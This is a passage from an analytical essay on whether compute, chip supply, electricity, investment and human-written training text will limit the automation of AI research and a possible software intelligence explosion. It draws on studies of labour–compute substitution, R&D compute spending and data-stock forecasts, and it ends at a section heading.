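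The objection therefore requires labour and compute to be roughly in balance now, after a decade in which one grew far more than the other. Sceptics can point to OpenAI's budget, which suggests that they are. But if the two were strong complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on compute as it became cheaper, just as a household that needs a fixed amount of salt spends a smaller share of its income on it when the price falls. Data on companies' spending can test this prediction.

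### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first serious attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, it will use more compute per researcher, and the size of that shift shows how well one replaces the other. The equation is

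ln(K/H) = c + σ ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, p is the price of a unit of computation, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and c is a constant for each company. They assume that AI did no research of its own before 2025.

With this equation, the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a company whose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute will use about 28% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute would be good substitutes, so there would be no ceiling.

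Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow as frontier models do. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

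The answers differ because the price of computation fell steeply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the decade, a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies spent more on experiments even as experiments became more expensive, as they would if labour could not readily replace them.

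The two answers lead to very different forecasts. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above one, a software intelligence explosion requires only that AI researchers improve algorithms faster than new ideas become harder to find. If σ is below one, each improvement must make the next so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this second condition fairly implausible, and decades of growing research budgets suggest they are right.

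Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute most companies used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the second estimate can't capture how companies reacted when it did change. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. And because they calculated research compute from training compute, adding training compute to the equation was bound to explain most of the variation and leave little for prices to explain. The first estimate uses better data, but it leaves out the growth in the size of useful experiments, which is what worries the sceptics.

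### How AI companies divide their chips

Epoch AI has since published better figures on research compute. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. By its estimate, only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on final training runs for the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5, which probably took 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months. The other 90% went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

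Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these documents to repeat the exercise:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
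| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimate for MiniMax is particularly uncertain, because about 40% of its training compute may have gone into one video model whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips often sit idle between experiments or during debugging, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

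The split of compute between experiments and final runs also changes from year to year, though Whitfill and Wu had to assume it was constant. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its main model shrank.

These figures support the sceptics' premise that AI research consists largely of experiments. But if AI researchers had halved the cost of everything at OpenAI in 2024 except the final runs, they would have freed over $2 billion of compute, more than four times what the final runs cost.

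Companies with few chips offer a rough test of how far ingenuity can make up for a lack of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of its training compute. But companies that are behind can copy the leaders. They read their papers, hear rumours about what worked, and train on their models' output. Anthropic says that MiniMax drew over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. An AI company at the frontier with a fixed stock of chips would have nobody to copy, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of how fast such a company could progress.

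AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that a leading company will use only 5–10% of its compute to run them, against 35% for their experiments and 20% for synthetic data. OpenAI has since reported that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of coding-agent time for each human working day. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Across the whole company, not just in research, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produces 99.8% of the text that models generate, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

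OpenAI's use of coding agents is growing very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures it at customer prices. A year of monthly doublings would multiply it by about 4,000, far beyond any plausible growth in the supply of chips. OpenAI will therefore have to limit its agents or give them chips now used for experiments, unless agents become much cheaper to run. They are getting cheaper. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), one of the smaller GPT-5.6 models matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price.

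An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that chips are already scarce there. New security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other projects onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, although some may not have been very valuable.

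OpenAI also found that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its stock of chips had also grown a lot, so the increase isn't clear evidence that agents get more out of the same chips. The company calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

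A separate argument concerns training compute rather than experimental compute, and it could undermine the evidence for rapid software progress. An earlier study by Epoch AI and others estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

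Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a total of 21.7-fold, but the modern model was only 7.9 times more efficient than one of the older type. Even with generous allowances for inventions they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, a tiny part of the 22,000-fold gain.

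Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of several sizes. They compared the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and underlies nearly all of today's language models. The Transformer makes better use of extra compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extrapolated both trends to the compute that typical notable models used in 2023, the gap widened to 352 times.

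A second gain of this kind came from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Guidelines from 2020 favoured larger models, but in 2022 researchers found that the two should grow in equal proportion. This change helped more as models grew, and by 2023 it gave a gain of 3.7 times. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted added a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplying all the gains together gives a total of about 3,360 times, and the two that grow with scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

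If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was the growing benefit of two old ones as companies trained larger models, and much of the improvement would not have happened if models had stayed the same size. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading the usual measure can be with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

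In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that calculations about recursive self-improvement like Eth and Davidson's overstate researchers' contribution if larger training runs caused part of the growth in efficiency. These calculations divide all of that growth by the growth in research effort. A company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on gains that depend on larger training runs.

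The evidence for this is weaker than the precise figures make it seem. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable values in a network). They got the 352-fold gap by extending their results to runs about 100,000 times larger than their LSTM runs, so small errors in the slopes would change it considerably. They did not test improvements in data, and left out reinforcement learning and other methods that companies adopted after 2023. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of software progress, and notes that models had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scale.

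The pattern might also reflect what companies were looking for. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a method that halved the compute needed for training was worth only about six months of budget growth, while a method whose benefits grew with scale became more valuable every year. Companies that expected more chips therefore had good reason to look for methods that improve with scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look harder for methods that work at any scale. This might explain why few gains of that kind are on record, but it doesn't show that many remain to be found. Halving the compute for a training run was always useful, and Ho suspects that methods for doing so are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already.

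Gains that depend on scale also weaken Davidson's hope that small tests can replace large ones. Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (May 2025) that his group at the University of Chicago had found that the improvements that matter most at scale take the most compute to find and confirm. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

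But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also partly support Davidson. The team detected the Transformer's advantage with tiny models, by comparing how fast each type of model improved as it grew, not just how well each did at one size. AI researchers could screen new ideas in the same way. Such a difference is easier to see in hindsight, though, and nobody knows how many of the improvements that matter in today's largest models would have shown up in a test this small.

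Ho's and Davidson's estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will make training at least 100,000 times more efficient in under a year once AI has automated the research. Ho leans towards thinking that compute will be a serious bottleneck, but gives roughly a 15% chance of about the same outcome. Both therefore think some limit will probably prevent an explosion of that size. Neither estimate rules out a smaller one, such as a hundredfold gain in a year, which would still be far faster than any progress so far.

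### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of the existing data will reveal little more, and that researchers should run experiments on AI research itself. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress each group makes. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most chips to their best researchers and most promising projects, so nobody can tell whether progress came from the chips or the people. If researchers with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, compute would be much less of a bottleneck than sceptics think.

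They also propose testing how well new algorithms that succeed in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most do, AI researchers can do much of their work on small models. If many fail, or if the best ones look useless in small runs, the company will need large experiments however many researchers it has. Another experiment would separate gains due to better algorithms from gains due to better data. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such tests have a practical limit, because testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

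Varying compute alone would show only how much compute matters at the present mix of people and chips, but the dispute is about a future with vastly more labour per chip. To reveal ρ, an experiment would have to vary the amount of labour too, which AI agents now make possible. A company could give ten agents, a thousand agents and a hundred thousand agents the same chips and the same research problem. The range would need to be wide because small increases in labour might not distinguish between values of ρ. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour speeds up research 3.2 times if ρ is zero and 2.4 times if it is −0.4, a difference that noise could easily hide. With a thousand times the labour, the speedups would be 32 times and 4.9 times.

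## Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

The leading AI companies' stocks of chips have grown several-fold each year, so even if chips limit research, the limit keeps rising. A sceptic whose argument relies on a shortage of chips has to show that this growth will slow soon enough to matter.

### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. More recent growth looks slower. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that pace continues, total capacity will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

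Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). Few technologies have spread that quickly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* notes that mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s.

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while the leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips or devote more of their own to a single run. They still have some room to do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If two companies started with 20% and quadrupled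 their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double within two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, after which they could grow only as fast as the industry.

Building times may slow growth before then. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes, and investors won't commit all the money at once while returns are uncertain. AI companies could still raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. But that would leave a smaller share for the experiments that automated research would depend on.

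### Fabrication and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, does the advanced packaging for nearly all leading AI chips, joining processors to the fast memory they need. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* estimates the number of silicon wafers TSMC packages this way at 117,000 in 2023, 370,000 in 2024, 670,000 in 2025 and a million in 2026. Yearly growth falls from 3.2-fold to 1.8-fold and then 1.5-fold. If these estimates are right, better chips have to supply a growing share of the increase in computing power. For new capacity to grow 2.5-fold in 2026, each wafer would have to provide about 1.7 times as much computing power as in 2025.

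Some manufacturers are achieving improvements of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful. But one strong quarter is weak evidence of the yearly trend.

Memory matters most for running AI agents, since chips that wait for data can't use their full computing power. In November, Epoch AI published an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company that wants to run many AI researchers has therefore gained more from recent hardware than the usual figures suggest. Training experiments rely more on raw computing power, so they have gained less.

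Chip fabrication already limits AI companies. Demand for chips exceeds supply, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in early 2026. But compute can still grow around 2.5-fold a year, which is more than some of the boldest forecasts require. AI 2027 assumed that the world's stock of AI compute would grow only 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with chip performance rising 1.35-fold and the number of chips 1.65-fold each year.

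### Electricity and the grid

AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's power capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold over the previous two years. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or roughly tripled each year, by Epoch AI's count.

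Developers are struggling to connect so many new data centres to the grid. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on figures from the property firm of that name, reports that capacity in the main US markets reached 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, yet the vacancy rate fell to 1.4%. Power and local approvals were among the main constraints. US utilities plan to spend $1.4 trillion on the grid by 2030, largely because of data centres, but much of that work will take years.

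Many projects run late as a result. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 missed their dates. Patrizio warned in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026), that as much as half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be late.

Delays on this scale can put the industry behind schedule without slowing its growth. Suppose planned capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, and half of every year's plan arrives a year late. Each year then brings half of its own plan and half of the previous year's, which was only 40% as large. The total is 70% of the year's plan, which puts the industry about five months behind schedule. Capacity still grows 2.5-fold a year, but from a lower level. Growth would slow only if the delays kept getting longer or affected a rising share of projects.

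### Local opposition to data centres

Residents have become much better at stopping data centres, which they blame for higher electricity prices, among other things. At least 20 US projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, according to an Economist article cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports a similar number for that quarter, 25 cancellations in all of 2025 and six in 2024.

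Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, which also counts delays, finds that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that quarter. The same tracker counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Another tracker, Relae, found 16 cancellations in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and used zoning bans against four more, while developers withdrew the other five.

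Estimates of the value of cancelled data centre projects differ widely. In June, The Economist put cancellations over three years at $85 billion, whereas Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives three times as much for about nine months. Neither total shows how much computing capacity the industry has lost, because developers would have spent the money over several years and can often build elsewhere. Opposition also sometimes fails. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* said in October that the cancellations were real but that construction starts were still rising sharply.

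New laws could do more damage than individual cancellations. State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. New York has since launched a statewide moratorium on new "hyperscale" (very large) data centres. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) cites it in describing a shift towards regulation before developers have proposed a project. By Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so a national moratorium would be a serious setback. But if it applied only to new projects, those already under construction would keep adding capacity for a year or more.

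### Spending and revenue

Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US GDP. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

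AI companies' revenue has grown quickly too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute was doubling to about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. Revenue would therefore have more than covered compute, though not necessarily its other costs. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies across the industry get most of their budgets from investors who expect future profits.

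This makes money the limit most likely to bind suddenly. Investors can stop paying for new power stations after a disappointing quarter, but the existing ones would remain. Even if spending on chips stopped rising, the stock of chips would keep growing for some time. When a stock has tripled in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If spending then stayed flat and chips became 30% better value each year, as Epoch AI says they have in the past, the stock would grow by about 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

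*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, predicts that growth in training compute will reach its financial limit around 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it argues, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI's progress on longer tasks. They assume that a model's time horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. They also assume that algorithms improve according to

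dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is experimental compute, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Research labour does not appear in the equation at all. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by supposing that compute, not people, is the main bottleneck.

The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is then a fixed multiple of that rate. For example, if compute growth slows from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its exponential growth rate halves, so each doubling of the time horizon takes twice as long.

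To estimate the size of the slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assume that spending keeps growing at the 2029–30 rate afterwards. They also assume that the computation a dollar buys keeps increasing as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

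The slowdown delays distant milestones much more than nearby ones. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because models have further to go and would have to make more of that progress after the slowdown.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, since models in one family use nearly the same algorithms. A constant relationship between compute and time horizon fitted quite well over about four orders of magnitude, though gains tapered off slightly at the top. If that tapering is real, the delays are much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, as halving compute growth then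 cut growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

This forecast is not evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because its equation rules one out by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such explosion begins.

Data from the past year also count against the fixed ratio between compute and time horizons. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months instead of every seven, so their growth rate has nearly doubled, while OpenAI's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, has kept growing about fourfold a year. Something other than the quantity of compute must have changed. Companies may have found training methods that suit METR's tasks especially well, or AI may have begun to do a meaningful part of the research, which is the input the equation leaves out.

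In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. They also thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would bring month-long horizons sooner. The time horizons of public models have now reached 27 hours.

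From that starting point, a slowdown in 2028 matters much less. At the current pace, models reach a one-month horizon in September 2027 and about a two-month horizon by the end of that year, before the slowdown starts. If growth then halves, they reach a horizon of one working year in mid-2029 instead of the autumn of 2028, a delay of about nine months.

### Running out of GDP

The economist Basil Halperin argues more generally that AI will "run out of GDP". As Cunningham and colleagues (including Halperin) summarise it, productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. Exponential trends, such as the time horizon trend, have so far depended on AI taking a larger share of the economy every year, and that share cannot rise indefinitely.

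The size of the world economy limits how long investment in AI can keep growing quickly. If it starts at 1% of world output and grows by 70% a year while the economy stands still, it passes 10% in a little over four years and 100% in under nine. The leading companies would reach the limit sooner if they kept quadrupling their compute after there were no more chips to take over from other companies. According to Epoch AI, total investment would then have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP.

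Once AI's share of the economy stops rising, spending on AI can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year and chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the computing power that companies buy would grow by about a third annually instead of quadrupling. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, a time horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would then take about 17 months to double.

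The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and halving or doubling the affordable share moves the date by little more than a year. But the argument depends on the economy growing at roughly its usual rate, which people who expect transformative AI deny.

### When AI pays for its own chips

More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips that make AI more capable still. Halperin helped develop this reply to his own argument. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

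Cunningham and colleagues give the condition under which the economic feedback would sustain itself without any help from better algorithms:

ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] > 1

Here ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of output with respect to AI capabilities, and the other two terms are the elasticities of capabilities with respect to training compute and data. If 10% more chips and data raise output by 12%, the extra output can buy 12% more of both, and growth speeds up. If they raise output by only 6%, each round of growth is smaller than the last. Output can mean a country's GDP or a company's revenue.

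Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, probably faster than its compute. This suggests strong feedback, though better algorithms contributed to the growth and some of the customers may have come from competitors. Across the economy, the feedback is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

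In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of other tasks advances fast enough, a large assumption that sceptics reject. The simulation also assumes that AI can do all software research, so it shows what might follow from that automation but doesn't predict when it will happen.

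Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three kinds of feedback would sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. The likelier kinds are also slower. A company can install better software on its existing chips immediately, but a new chip must be designed and manufactured, and a large increase in production needs new factories.

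Spending can shift existing computing power between companies much faster than it can add to the total. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without increasing the world's supply. Economic feedback can therefore help one company within months, but it can speed up the whole industry only as fast as new capacity is built.

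### Two years or ten

Supply limits are a strong argument against extrapolating today's trends over ten years. Unless the economy grows much faster, compute growth has to slow sharply, probably around 2030. If AI hasn't automated AI research by then, doing so could take far longer than the trends suggest. Halperin is planning an essay on the subject, subtitled "Straight lines to long timelines".

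But many forecasts of automated AI research fall in 2027 or 2028, and a sceptic who rejects those forecasts needs a shortage that slows progress within about two years. Current figures don't suggest one. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be about six times as large in two years. Even if the exponential growth rate halved now, the stock would still grow 2.5-fold over that time. Late data centres and cancelled projects would delay progress by months. A collapse in investment could delay it for longer, but chips already installed would keep working.

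More chips would also ease the bottleneck in research. In the formula with labour and experimental compute, the ceiling on the speed of progress rises in proportion to compute. The estimates for manufacturing imply a ceiling of 5.7 times today's speed, which would rise to about 36 times with six times the chips. The near-term compute objection has to rest on how much experiments matter and on ideas becoming harder to find, because the supply of chips is unlikely to fail soon enough to support it.

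## The data objection, and how much human text is left

Extra chips help a company train a better model only if it also has enough data. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in *pretraining*, when they are trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it written by people and posted on the web. Compute for pretraining has grown about fourfold a year, but the web's stock of text grows by only about 3% a year, according to the figures that *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) starts from.

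### Why more compute calls for more text

Developers count text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. An English token is about 0.8 words on average. The compute for a training run, C, depends on the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

C ≈ 6ND

Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so the same budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. One of their three methods was to fit the equation

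L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the amount of text grows. The exponents α and β came out nearly equal, which is why the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 guidelines had instead recommended responding to a tenfold budget with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text.

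To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. The rule is approximate, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, mentions evidence that the best ratio is lower with better data.

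If D is 20 times N, the first equation becomes C ≈ 0.3D². The need for text therefore grows with the square root of compute. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a company needs about 2.2 times as much text each year.

### A forecast from before 2025

The best-known estimate of how long the text will last comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised June 2024). They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each, at four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

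They then assumed that only 10–40% of web text is worth using once duplicates are removed, because much of it is junk. But a model can train on the same text more than once, which they thought could make the remainder worth up to five times its size. In their 2024 summary, Villalobos and colleagues put the resulting "effective stock" at around 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets contained 10–15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues expected demand for training data to catch up with the stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. News reports emphasised the early end of the range. For example, O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, is an Associated Press story with a headline warning that text could run out "as early as 2026".

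At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²), or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The text could therefore support a run 54 times as large. If training compute grew fivefold a year, runs would reach that size in two and a half years, around the start of 2028.

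Companies no longer publish the size of their largest runs, so estimates for 2026 are rougher. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov bases his estimates on the power and chips available to each company. He puts the largest pretraining runs at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for models of 2026, 6 × 10²⁷ for 2027 and 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028. By his figures, human text would also last until about 2028.

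The demand forecast has held up well where anyone can check it. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and 2.4-fold annual growth implies 36 trillion in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion that year, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion. The range of 2026 to 2032 still appears in discussions, including Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* and a Chinese newspaper article from October 2026. These discussions take the range from the same forecast, so they don't independently confirm it.

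### Why the text could run out sooner

Villalobos and colleagues based their main forecast on the 20-token rule. But small models are cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests. Developers call this overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of five, to 100 tokens per parameter, would bring the shortage forward by a year.

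Many recent models are also *sparse*, meaning each token passes through only part of the network. This saves compute, but a sparse model needs more text for each parameter in use. Nesov starts from Meta's finding that 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, and multiplies that by three or six, depending on how sparse the model is.

The table applies each ratio to a stock of 300 trillion tokens. The last column assumes that the largest runs start at Nesov's figure for 2026 and grow fivefold a year.

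| Tokens per active parameter | Kind of model | Largest run the text supports (operations) | Years until runs reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla rule | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 |
| 100 | Overtrained fivefold | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.9 |
| 120 | Sparse, about 1/8 of parameters active | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.8 |
| 240 | Very sparse, about 1/30 active | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.3 |

So with current designs the stock could run short in 2027, a year before the forecast's central date. Nesov reaches a similar conclusion using a different stock of 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. He thinks companies have enough data for their 2026 models, but that 2027 models would ideally use 1.75 times as much data as exists, and 2028 models 4.5 times as much.

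A company that runs short of text in this sense can still train a larger model, but it can no longer split its compute between parameters and data in the best way. It has to repeat text or put more of the compute into parameters. Small departures from the best split raise the loss only slightly, so the first effects would be mild.

### "Peak data"

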